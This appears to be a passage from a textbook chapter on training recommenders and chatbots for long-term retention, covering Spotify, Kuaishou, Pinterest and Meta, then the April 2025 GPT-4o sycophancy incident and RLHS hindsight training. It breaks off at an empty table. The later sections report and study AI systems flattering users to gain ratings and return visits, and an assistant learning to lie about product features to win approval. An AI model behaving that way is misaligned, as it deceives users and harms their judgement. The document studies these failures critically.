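An index learned from past behaviour can stop working once a company starts optimizing it. Sigerson and colleagues describe how this could happen with notifications. Activity on day 7 may predict activity on day 60 in past experiments. A team that notices this can send everyone a notification every seven days, which raises day-7 activity without making anyone more attached to the service.

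The *Globe* had limited scope for this, because its policy could only choose from a short list of offers. Outside events can also change the link between early and late behaviour, and Eckles argued in the MIT IDE interview that the pandemic was a reason to keep experimenting. Yang and colleagues had already found that the one discount common to their 2018 and 2019 experiments had somewhat different effects each time, and they dropped the older data when learning the second policy. The difference may have come partly from the offer itself, since in 2019 subscribers had to click a button within 24 hours to claim the discount.

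An AI agent that writes its own messages has far more ways to raise an index than a newspaper with six offers has. If its reward counted articles read in the first six months, it could learn to send alarming headlines that people open once and resent.

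## Spotify, Kuaishou and Pinterest: training recommenders for return visits

A recommender system chooses from thousands or millions of items, many times a day, whereas the *Boston Globe* chose from a handful of offers for each subscriber. Any single recommendation therefore has very little effect on whether someone still uses the service months later. Even so, Spotify, Kuaishou and Pinterest have trained recommenders to encourage return visits and tested them on live users. Spotify counted the days on which people came back to a recommended podcast, Kuaishou measured the time until a user next opened the app, and Pinterest predicted what people would do later in the same visit.

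### The value of a first listen

Podcasts on Spotify compete for a few prominent places on the app's home screen. The obvious method is to show each person the podcast they are most likely to try. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, point out that the podcasts people try are often not the ones they stick with. For podcasts that are new to the listener, their system gives each candidate the score

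score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected return days)

The 1 stands for the day of the first listen. Return days are the later days, within a 60-day window, on which the person plays the same podcast again. Suppose a celebrity interview series has a 10% chance of a first listen but usually only one return day, while a weekly science programme has a 6% chance and nine return days. The interviews score 0.10 × (1 + 1) = 0.2 and the science programme scores 0.06 × (1 + 9) = 0.6, so Spotify would recommend the science programme even though fewer people will try it.

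Spotify already had a model for the chance of a first listen. To predict return days, the researchers represented each listener's tastes and each podcast as lists of numbers, multiplied the two lists entry by entry and added up the results. They fitted each podcast's numbers to the behaviour of people who had discovered it more than 60 days earlier.

The general formula also subtracts what would happen without the recommendation:

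value = (chance of a listen with the recommendation − chance without it) × (listening days after a listen − listening days after no listen)

For new podcasts, the subtracted terms are close to zero, because few people would find a particular podcast on their own. Spotify checked this by selecting podcasts for some users without showing them the recommendation. These users were roughly a tenth as likely to discover the selected podcast as users who saw the recommendation. The subtraction matters much more for familiar podcasts, because a devoted fan will play tomorrow's episode anyway. The researchers studied familiar podcasts only in past data, without a live test.

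The return days come from people who used the existing version of Spotify, whose later recommendations may have reminded them of the podcast. The score therefore estimates the effect of changing one recommendation today while the rest of the system stays the same. If the scores are correct, choosing the highest-scoring option in every situation gives a policy at least as good as the old one. This is one round of policy iteration, the algorithm that Simester and colleagues used in their catalogue research. They could repeat it because they had a model of how customers moved between states. The Spotify team worked without such a model, so a second round would have needed new data on how people behave under the improved policy.

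The method makes several assumptions to estimate return days from past records. It assumes that recommending one podcast doesn't change how much someone listens to others, although Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that a good recommendation may replace other listening and a bad one may annoy people. It also assumes that how someone found a podcast makes no difference once they have listened to it, which lets the researchers learn from discoveries made anywhere in the app, including through search. Finally, it assumes that people leave Spotify at a fixed rate whatever the app recommends, so a system trained this way can learn which podcasts people come back to, but not which recommendations drive them off the app.

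The first live test used a banner on the home screen in 12 countries. Each user got one recommendation during the test week, and the researchers followed their listening for 60 days. For 37% of users, every policy picked the same podcast. Among the rest, the long-term policy led to fewer first listens than the usual one, but people spent 81% more minutes with the recommended podcast and played it on 32% more days. The median also rose by more than 80%, so a few heavy listeners can't explain the gain. The predicted return days closely matched the real ones, which supports the assumption about how people find podcasts.

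A second test changed a whole row of recommendations for nine weeks. In the eighth week, people in the long-term group listened to 1.7% more podcast minutes across the app, and 5.4% more of them had found a podcast they kept listening to. The 1.7% is a better measure of the system's benefit than the 81%, because it accounts for any other podcast listening that the recommended podcasts displaced. Some of the extra time may still have replaced music listening. The gain also grew over several weeks, so a short test would have underestimated it.

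### Where the saving in data comes from

Maystre and colleagues report that splitting the value in this way can reduce the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000. They reached this figure by comparing how precisely different methods could estimate the average value of two policies from the banner test. The broadest method added up a person's listening across all podcasts over 60 days. Their own method multiplied the share of people who tried the recommendation by the average listening time in 7,000 earlier discoveries.

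The broad method's standard error was more than 350 times larger. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the broad method would need about 122,500 (350²) times as many users to match the split method's precision, though the split method also needs its records of earlier discoveries. Even with 2.56 million users, the broad method could not distinguish the two policies.

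Much of the saving comes from ignoring other podcasts, because listening to them adds noise, like the apples in the key-and-door game. A third method, which measured 60-day listening to the recommended podcast directly instead of splitting it into two factors, was also far more precise than the broad method. But if the recommended podcast replaces another one, the broad method counts the loss and the narrow one doesn't. The figure of 120,000 is therefore valid only if the assumption about other listening holds. It also applies to comparing two averages, which is much simpler than ranking thousands of podcasts for each person.

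### Shortening the gap between sessions

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, trained its recommender on the kind of app-wide outcome that Spotify had found too noisy. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, define a session as the period from when a user opens the app to when they leave it. Each time the app requests more videos, the agent makes one decision and the system supplies six videos.

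Eight existing models predict how a user will respond to each candidate video, for example by watching for a long time, liking it or following its maker. The agent chooses eight weights between 0 and 4, one for each model, rather than choosing directly among a huge number of videos. The system then adds up the weighted predictions and shows the six videos with the highest totals.

The training signal is the time from the last request of one session to the first request of the next. The agent tries to minimize

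T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the gap after the current session, T₂ the gap after the next one, and so on. In the live system γ is 0.95 per session, which gives a horizon of about 20 sessions, or roughly a week for someone who opens the app three times a day. There is no discounting within a session. If the agent discounted by 0.95 at every request, the first request in a session of 50 would get only about 8% of the credit or blame for the gap that follows.

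The gap also depends on things unrelated to the videos, such as work, sleep and the news. To reduce this noise, the researchers divide the real gap by a predicted one. A separate model estimates the probability that a user will return within a cut-off time, which they set so that 60% of all gaps are shorter. The predicted gap is the cut-off multiplied by the probability that the user won't return by then. If the cut-off is 10 hours, a frequent user with an 80% chance of returning in time has a predicted gap of 2 hours, and an occasional user with a 30% chance has one of 7 hours. If both return after 3 hours, the frequent user's ratio is 1.5, which is worse than predicted, and the occasional user's is 0.43, which is better. The researchers cap the ratio at 3 so that a few very long absences don't dominate training. They also train separate policies for highly active and less active users,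 because the highly active users would otherwise dominate the data.

A user's return comes hours or days after the recommendations that may have caused it. The policy changes in the meantime, so the data come from an older version. Cai and colleagues give less weight to examples where the current policy has moved far from the one that collected the data. They also give the agent immediate rewards for watch time and interactions, and a bonus for trying things in situations it has rarely seen. The live system gives this immediate signal the same weight as return time, so its results don't come from training on return visits alone.

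In a simulator the researchers built from public Kuaishou data, a simple version of the agent that considered only the next gap between visits had an average return time of 2.001 days. Looking further ahead, with γ = 0.9, reduced this to 1.961 days. Adding the methods for noise, bias and delay reduced it to 1.892 days, a larger improvement than the longer horizon gave.

The live test compared the agent with a standard search method for setting the same weights. After about 100 days, the differences had settled at the following levels.

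| Measure | Gain over the standard method |
|---|---|
| App openings | +0.450% |
| Daily users | +0.2% |
| Users who return the next day | +0.053% |
| Users who return after seven days | +0.063% |

These gains are tiny for any one person. Someone who opens the app three times a day would open it about five more times a year. But for every 100 million daily users, a 0.2% rise adds 200,000 people a day. If 80% of those 100 million normally return the next day, a relative gain of 0.053% brings back about 42,000 more. Cai and colleagues say that on short-video platforms, even a gain of 0.01% in retention or 0.1% in daily users is statistically significant.

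Few companies could detect effects this small. At 80% retention, a test that measured one day's return visits would need about 7 million users in each group for a gain of 0.053% to be twice its standard error. In *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) tested a retention-focused ranking on the Japanese job-matching service Wantedly Visit, with about 20,000 users in each group. Users who heard from few recruiters were more likely to leave, so the new ranking moved them up recruiters' lists. The odds of leaving were about 4% lower in the group with the new ranking, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.128).

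It is also hard to tell from Kuaishou's design which video brought someone back, because the agent only sets weights for a whole batch. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) treats retention as a sign of how satisfied the user was at the end of a session and passes the credit back to each recommended item.

### Rewards from the rest of the visit

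In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe Pinterest's newer system. They looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts later activity, and used that as the reward instead of return visits.

The researchers began with people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers trained a model to predict who would do this from what each person did on the day between the two fortnights. Given one person who became active and one who didn't, the model ranked them correctly 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

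Some obvious signals of later activity were misleading, including how many Pins (the images and videos people collect on the site) a person clicked. Higher click counts predicted more activity, but people who see more Pins also click more. When the researchers counted clicks per Pin seen and compared that rate with the person's own recent average, more clicking predicted less activity. Saving Pins and exploring related ones in depth predicted more activity under both measures.

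The team built three rewards from these findings. The first adds up valuable actions later in the session, such as saves, downloads and screenshots, and gives less weight to those further from the recommended Pin. The second penalizes Pins that people close almost as soon as they open them, without doing anything useful afterwards. The third favours Pins that people engage with but that are unlike anything in their established interests.

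Pinterest's ranking model already predicted several immediate responses to each Pin, and the team added the later rewards as further predictions:

score = w₁ × chance of a save + w₂ × chance of a click + … + w₅ × predicted later reward

A Pin that is slightly less likely to be saved can therefore rank higher if it tends to start a productive session. The team tuned the weights separately so that immediate engagement stayed about the same. For new interests, they instead doubled the weight of the relevant training examples. Neither method needs reinforcement learning, so a company can add such rewards to almost any ranking model that learns from past behaviour.

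The table shows the results on Pinterest's home feed. A "successful session" includes at least one action such as a search, a save or opening a Pin.

| Added reward | Successful sessions | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Later downloads and screenshots | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for quickly closed Pins, after a correction | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

The reward for later actions also raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%, and a version for notifications raised it by about 0.11%. The number of weekly users is a better measure of retention than the number of successful sessions, which partly counts the same kinds of action that the rewards encourage.

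The correction in the table followed a failed first launch. The team had applied the penalty to every Pin that people closed within a second. Overall home feed results improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users, the people Pinterest most needed to keep, were coming back less. It also showed that the home feed was drawing activity away from other parts of Pinterest. Less active users decide faster whether a Pin interests them, so the team lowered their threshold to half a second. In a month-long test of the corrected version, the trends in daily and weekly users were positive for both less active and more active users.

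It remains uncertain whether the rewards lead to return visits. Wang and colleagues found that deeper actions are associated with longer sessions, and that people return sooner after longer sessions. But they describe this evidence as observational, so something else may explain both the saving and the returning, as with the newspaper readers who had plenty of free time.

An earlier Pinterest system used a signal closer to a real return. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) trained the ranking model to predict whether a person would save a Pin and then go back to it, mostly by opening it again within a week. In a two-month test with 24 million users, this raised the number of active users by 0.1%. The same gain across Pinterest's more than 500 million users would be about half a million people.

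Meta had already tried adding a long-term prediction to an existing score, in its advertising auctions. Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, ranked each ad by

score = (1 − α) × (bid × chance of a conversion now) + α × expected conversions over the following days

A conversion is whatever the advertiser wants the user to do, such as buying something or subscribing. The researchers set α to 0.96 in favour of the long term, but because the two parts are on different scales, the long-term part made up less than 8% of the total. They estimated the long-term part by temporal-difference learning under the existing auction, so this too is a single step of policy improvement. In a six-week test with about 40 million users in each group, conversions rose by 4–10% while the number of ads stayed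 about the same. This is a large gain for advertisers, but the test didn't show whether people were happier with what they bought.

### What each system can learn

| | Spotify | Kuaishou | Pinterest (2026) | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome used in training | Days spent with the recommended podcast | Time until the next session, plus watch time and interactions | Later actions in the session, quick closures, new interests | Conversions |
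| How far ahead it looks | 60 days | About 20 sessions | The rest of the session | About 15 days |
| Main assumption | Other listening doesn't change | A shorter gap than predicted reflects better videos | Deeper sessions cause return visits | Later conversions measure long-term value |
| Effect of a user leaving for good | None, because departures are fixed in advance | At most the capped penalty for a long gap | None, unless the session also looks poor | No further conversions |

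The gains in live tests don't show which method is best, because each company compared its system with a different baseline and measured different things. Kuaishou's reward measures return visits most directly, but it took the most engineering to make usable. Spotify and Pinterest got clearer signals by choosing outcomes closer to the recommendation, so they rely more on assumptions about how those outcomes relate to the whole customer relationship. Of the four systems, only Meta's assigns no future value to users who leave, which it defines as not returning within 15 days.

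Pinterest's approach seems the easiest for other companies to copy, as long as they run long tests that measure return visits directly. The broadband company could predict whether a conversation will lead to a repeat complaint and include that prediction in its agent's reward, without waiting for next year's renewals. It would still need to check whether fewer complaints lead to more renewals.

### Whether returning users are better served

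There is some evidence that return visits track quality better than immediate clicks do. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects experience from seven large platforms. In one experiment, Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking for a random group of users, which mainly let through more clickbait and pages full of ads. These users were more active than others after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube showed fewer sensational videos, watch time fell by 0.5% within three weeks, then rose above its old level by the third month.

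Both reversals took longer than a session or a week to appear. Facebook's came sometime between one month and two years, so even Spotify's 60-day window might have been too short to detect it. A system trained on outcomes only a few weeks ahead could learn to favour content that people later tire of.

In theory, a farsighted platform can benefit both its users and itself. Besbes and Kanoria (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a platform that learns each user's tastes from their choices. Optimizing for engagement can greatly reduce the value users get, but a policy designed around that value comes close to the best possible result for both value and engagement as the discount factor approaches 1. It recommends popular items alongside riskier ones that a user may love or dislike. Spotify's system similarly gives up some first listens to recommend podcasts that people stay with.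 But the policy in the model relies on assumptions about what users value, and a company that only rewards return visits doesn't have that information.

People may also return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives, as *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out. A chatbot can bring users back by flattering them, and a recommender may be able to change people's tastes to suit what it offers. Kuaishou's agent would get the same reward for any return visits gained in these ways as for those gained with better videos, because all of them would shorten the gap between sessions.

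The published results from Spotify, Kuaishou and Pinterest are measures of behaviour, such as listening time, app openings and saves. The closest to a direct sign of satisfaction is that Pinterest users hid and reported fewer Pins after the corrected penalty. Asking people how they feel about a service in general is unlikely to show whether they are more satisfied, because ranking changes seldom shift the answers enough to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in well-being between users who had a major ranking change and a group that had gone without it for six months. They caution that such results don't prove a platform has no effect.

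Questions about single items work better. Five of the seven platforms already asked users questions such as whether a post was worth their time, and trained models to predict how other users would answer. One platform's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers, but several platforms found that at least one such model was associated with long-term retention. A company could add these predictions to its ranking score, as Pinterest did with later saves, and then compare what users say about the recommendations with how often they come back.

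## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: users liked flattery and came back for it

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it told users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. For example, a user jokingly proposed opening a café that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and blamed short-term feedback. Reporters later learned that the update had also done better in early tests on a longer-term measure, daily return visits, which suggested that the flattery brought users back.

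### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model writes responses to a prompt, which are scored on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes the highly scored responses more likely. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

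Changes that look harmless one at a time can together make training favour flattery, as an invented example shows. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight and user ratings 20%, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.66. The two answers tie when the main signal's weight falls to 60%. Three changes that each cut that weight by seven percentage points would bring it to 59%, and training would start to favour the flattering answer, even though none of the changes would have reversed the ranking when tested separately.

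OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no evaluation for it. The testers could therefore offer only their impressions, and OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable results.

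The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This change quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### When the longer-term measure agrees with the ratings

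OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two explanations, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. By this explanation, the incident resembles the broadband company's add-on, which raises this month's revenue but loses the customer later.

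Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a different account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had produced many candidate updates and tested the best few on users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH went too far in prolonging conversations and validating the user, but OpenAI released it anyway.

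A longer horizon would not have corrected this error if training counted return visits as the outcome. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that flattering replies earn an average rating of 0.9 per day and 70% of users return the next day, while honest replies earn 0.8 and 65% return. Under the formula for customer lifetime value, m/(1−γr), flattery leads by 0.9 to 0.8 when γ = 0 and by 2.69 to 2.09 when γ = 0.95, so the longer horizon strengthens the incentive to flatter. In the add-on example, honest advice had the higher value at long horizons only because the dishonest policy had the lower retention rate.

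HH's advantage might have faded over time. The update was live for only a few days, and ChatGPT's most vocal users hated it from the start. When Facebook let more clickbait into its feed, the rise in activity became a fall only after more than a month. A short A/B test of a chatbot could miss a similar reversal.

Evidence from other versions of GPT-4o makes a quick reversal look less likely, though. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal report on how OpenAI trained the model. ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on the users' choices. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers and pick a favourite. One person who worked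 on the model described the effect on daily users as a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

The same features that brought people back seem to have harmed some of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused the crisis, and OpenAI has said that the chatbot's causal role is unsettled. In an earlier study, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and surveyed more than 4,000 users. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may do harm, or people who are already lonely or distressed may use ChatGPT more. Either way, a company that treats frequent use as evidence of welfare will wrongly conclude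 that some of its worst-off users are doing well.

Other devoted users say the model helped them. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* describes a man who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt and inspiring him to repair his relationship with his parents. A count of daily users does not distinguish his return visits from those of someone becoming delusional.

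### What OpenAI changed, and the pressure to keep users

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. These safeguards address the April failure more directly than a longer horizon does, because they rely on a standard other than users' approval. They came too late for the version that OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding.

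In August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break in long sessions. But the company still tracks whether people come back each day, week or month, and treats their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. People may come back for flattery as well as for useful advice, so a return visit doesn't show which they received, and HH would have scored well on this measure.

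That month OpenAI also replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less agreeable and, according to experts Hill and Valentino-DeVries consulted, safer. Many users found it cold and complained so strongly that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

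In December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the report that Low reposts. The company said it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and safety systems. Neither statement gives the weight of user ratings in the reward, so outsiders can't tell how much training now differs from the method used in April.

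OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal (republished by To Vima) that the company had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) puts at about 100,000 people. By then only subscribers could use it, and they had to select it from a menu for every new chat, so the figure understates how many people would have used it if it had been the default. More than 20,000 people signed petitions over its removal.

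OpenAI has remained under commercial pressure. ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and still had a problem with subscribers leaving, as relayed in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI has also begun showing adverts in ChatGPT, which give each visit a direct cash value. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* announced in May 2026 that the trial would expand to five more countries. Former OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig worries in DT Next's *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit* that adverts will add to an existing habit of optimizing for daily users. OpenAI's principles, as Hitzig describes them, rule out optimizing engagement solely for advertising revenue, which leaves room to do so for other reasons.

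### Trust in advice that doesn't deserve it

Controlled experiments give better evidence of what flattery does to people than the ChatGPT incident, which involved several changes at once and no published data. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common flattery is. They gave 11 leading models more than 11,000 prompts. Among responses that took a clear position, the models affirmed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that they were, the models still affirmed the person's actions 51% of the time.

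The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half, chosen at random, got a sycophantic model, and the rest got one that disapproved of their actions. The table shows the difference the sycophantic model made in these live chats, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

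| Participants' rating | Effect of the sycophantic model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Trust in the model's competence | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

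A single flattering conversation made people surer of themselves, less willing to apologize and more eager to come back. In letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

These results show a difference between *trust*, the user's attitude, and *trustworthiness*, whether the advice deserves that attitude. In the imagined disputes, the sycophantic reply contradicted the forum's consensus and was less likely to consider the other person's point of view, yet readers trusted its source more. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest". A company that rewarded its chatbot for high scores on user trust surveys would be training it to flatter.

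How much people trusted a reply was also a poor predictor of how much it influenced them. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply was from a person and others that the same reply was from an AI system. Those told it was from an AI trusted it less and rated its advice lower, but flattery distorted their judgement just as much. A friendlier tone made no difference to participants' judgement either, so making a sycophantic model sound more neutral is unlikely to help.

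The broadband customer eventually sees the insurance charge on a bill, but someone who loses a friend after a chatbot wrongly took their side may never learn that the advice was bad, and may even return to the chatbot for comfort. The friend is also harmed, but isn't a user and so isn't counted in retention figures. Because return visits don't measure such harm, feedback that users give once they know the outcome may be a better signal.

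Participants in the experiments said they would return, but nobody tracked whether they did, and one conversation can't show whether the attraction wears off. In the live chats, the researchers screened for conflicts similar to four examples but couldn't know who had been at fault. Some participants may have been right, and the disapproving model would then have deserved less trust. The imagined disputes avoid this problem but are less realistic. The study also compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from people disliking criticism. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in *Science*, accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but argues that questions of method and interpretation remain.

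### A proposal to train for well-being

If neither ratings nor return visits measure what is good for users, developers could try to train for it directly. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that providers should offer at least one widely available mode optimized for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose the assistant's role. A "concierge" carries out requests, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with the user, and a "coach" challenges the user when it matters. The assistant would briefly justify any pushback, and the user could overrule it.

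The proposal covers advice about relationships, habits and hard decisions. Anderson and colleagues consider immediate approval a reasonable target for tasks such as coding and summarizing. In their example, it fails when a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a pleasant and defensible answer each time, but weeks of it can keep the user from facing the truth, and that harm would not show up in ratings of single responses.

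They describe three kinds of training signal. The cheapest scores each response for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would still have to check that these features predict better outcomes. A more expensive option is a model that predicts, partway through a conversation, how things will eventually turn out for the user. Training can then reward each change in the prediction:

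extra reward = γΦ(after the response) − Φ(before it)

Φ is the predicted outcome. With γ = 1, a reassuring answer that lowers the predicted chance of a good outcome from 0.60 to 0.55 immediately reduces the assistant's reward by 0.05, even if the user gives it a thumbs-up. This method is similar to RUDDER, which moves a late reward to the action that earned it, and both depend on accurate predictions. The most expensive option compares whole conversations by their later results and favours those that users regret less. It doesn't require assigning credit to each response, but someone has to collect the results over weeks or months.

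One objection is that long-term well-being is too hard to measure. Follow-up surveys are sparse and biased, and collecting them at scale could turn into surveillance. Anderson and colleagues propose voluntary follow-ups that gather as little data as possible. They also point out that companies already optimize for engagement, which shapes people's lives without anyone auditing the effect. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't make long-term well-being measurable. The paper cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, who found that people readily follow personal advice from AI without any improvement in their well-being. If the average effect of advice is that close to zero, a general life-satisfaction score will contain very little information about which answers were good. Asking whether someone regrets a particular decision seems more promising, though people in serious trouble may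 be the least likely to reply.

Others object that an assistant trained for people's own good would impose its designers' values. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and be able to switch it off. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. Making the mode optional also limits what it can achieve, since a user attached to a flattering chatbot has little reason to select "coach" and can leave it at the first unwelcome answer. An opt-in mode avoids most of the paternalism, but it does so by leaving the default unchanged, which is where the April update did its damage.

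A third group of critics would leave training as it is and change the product instead, adding instructions, warnings and break reminders. This is faster and easier to reverse than changing the training. Anderson and colleagues reply that these measures would constantly have to counteract a model whose training favours approval. OpenAI's response in April 2025 partly supports both sides, since the new system prompt reduced much of the harm overnight, but the company still replaced the model the next day.

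## Hindsight simulation: asking for feedback after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the results of a chatbot's advice instead of waiting to see them. Its main example is a shopping assistant. If customers rate the assistant at the end of the chat, it can raise its score by promising more than the product delivers, but the false promise counts against it if they rate it after trying the product.

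### Foresight and hindsight

OpenAI used a form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) when it trained GPT-4o on users' choices between responses. A shopping assistant can learn the same way, but customers rate the sales chat before they have used the product, so the rating depends on what they expect. Liang and colleagues call this rating the *foresight value*. They replace it with a *hindsight value*, which relies on a *world model*, a program that predicts what happens after the customer chooses.

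foresight value = expected utility, given what the customer believes after the chat

hindsight value = expected utility, given what the world model predicts

Utility here is the discounted sum of later benefits to the customer. The assistant can change the customer's beliefs just by talking, but it can't directly influence the world model's prediction this way, provided the chat is excluded from the model's input.

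This separation explains why even a poor simulator can help. Suppose a customer needs a TV with 8K resolution, and the one on offer doesn't have it. Buying a TV that meets the need is worth 1, buying one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant claims that the TV has 8K and the customer is 90% convinced, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase and scores 0, so training on immediate ratings favours the lie. If a simulator then reveals the outcome and is right 80% of the time, the lie scores 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, on average, and training favours the honest answer. The simulator's mistakes make the penalty for lying smaller, but lying still scores below honesty as long as the simulator is right more than half the time. If the simulator instead took the assistant's claim in the chat as true, the lie would score 0.8 again.

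Hiding the chat from the simulator doesn't remove every problem, because the assistant still influences what the customer buys. If the simulator consistently overrates one brand, the assistant can learn to steer customers towards that brand, because the error doesn't average out over many purchases the way random errors do.

### The training loop

In each simulated visit, a customer needs a product with one particular feature and often wants the lowest price. The customer has three options, each with a price and eight features. The assistant sees the product details, although some features are unspecified. The customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about everything else.

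1. The customer talks to the assistant.
2. The customer buys one of the three options or nothing.
3. The world model simulates the outcome, such as whether the TV turns out to have 8K.
4. The customer compares this experience with one at a second store and picks the better service.
5. Training makes the assistant's responses more like those of the preferred store.

Here the outcome informs the rating, whereas hindsight credit assignment, despite the similar name, uses it to credit earlier actions.

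Liang and colleagues applied the loop to online shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the world model. Each task had 11,000 comparisons, 10,000 of them for training. The team trained the assistants with two common methods, PPO and DPO. PPO first trains a model to predict the preferences and then rewards the assistant for high predicted scores, while DPO adjusts the assistant directly on the comparisons.

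They also varied how much the customer learns afterwards. With *partial hindsight*, the customer gets limited information, such as whether the chosen product meets the requirement. With *full hindsight*, which the researchers call oracle hindsight, the customer gets all the information, including facts about the options they didn't buy.

### Scoring a purchase

To measure how well customers really did, the researchers gave each visit a utility score:

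- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any option with the feature, divided by the price paid

In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest TV with 8K resolution. The last column is for the case where option B, whose resolution was unspecified, turns out not to be 8K.

| Choice | Price | 8K resolution | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
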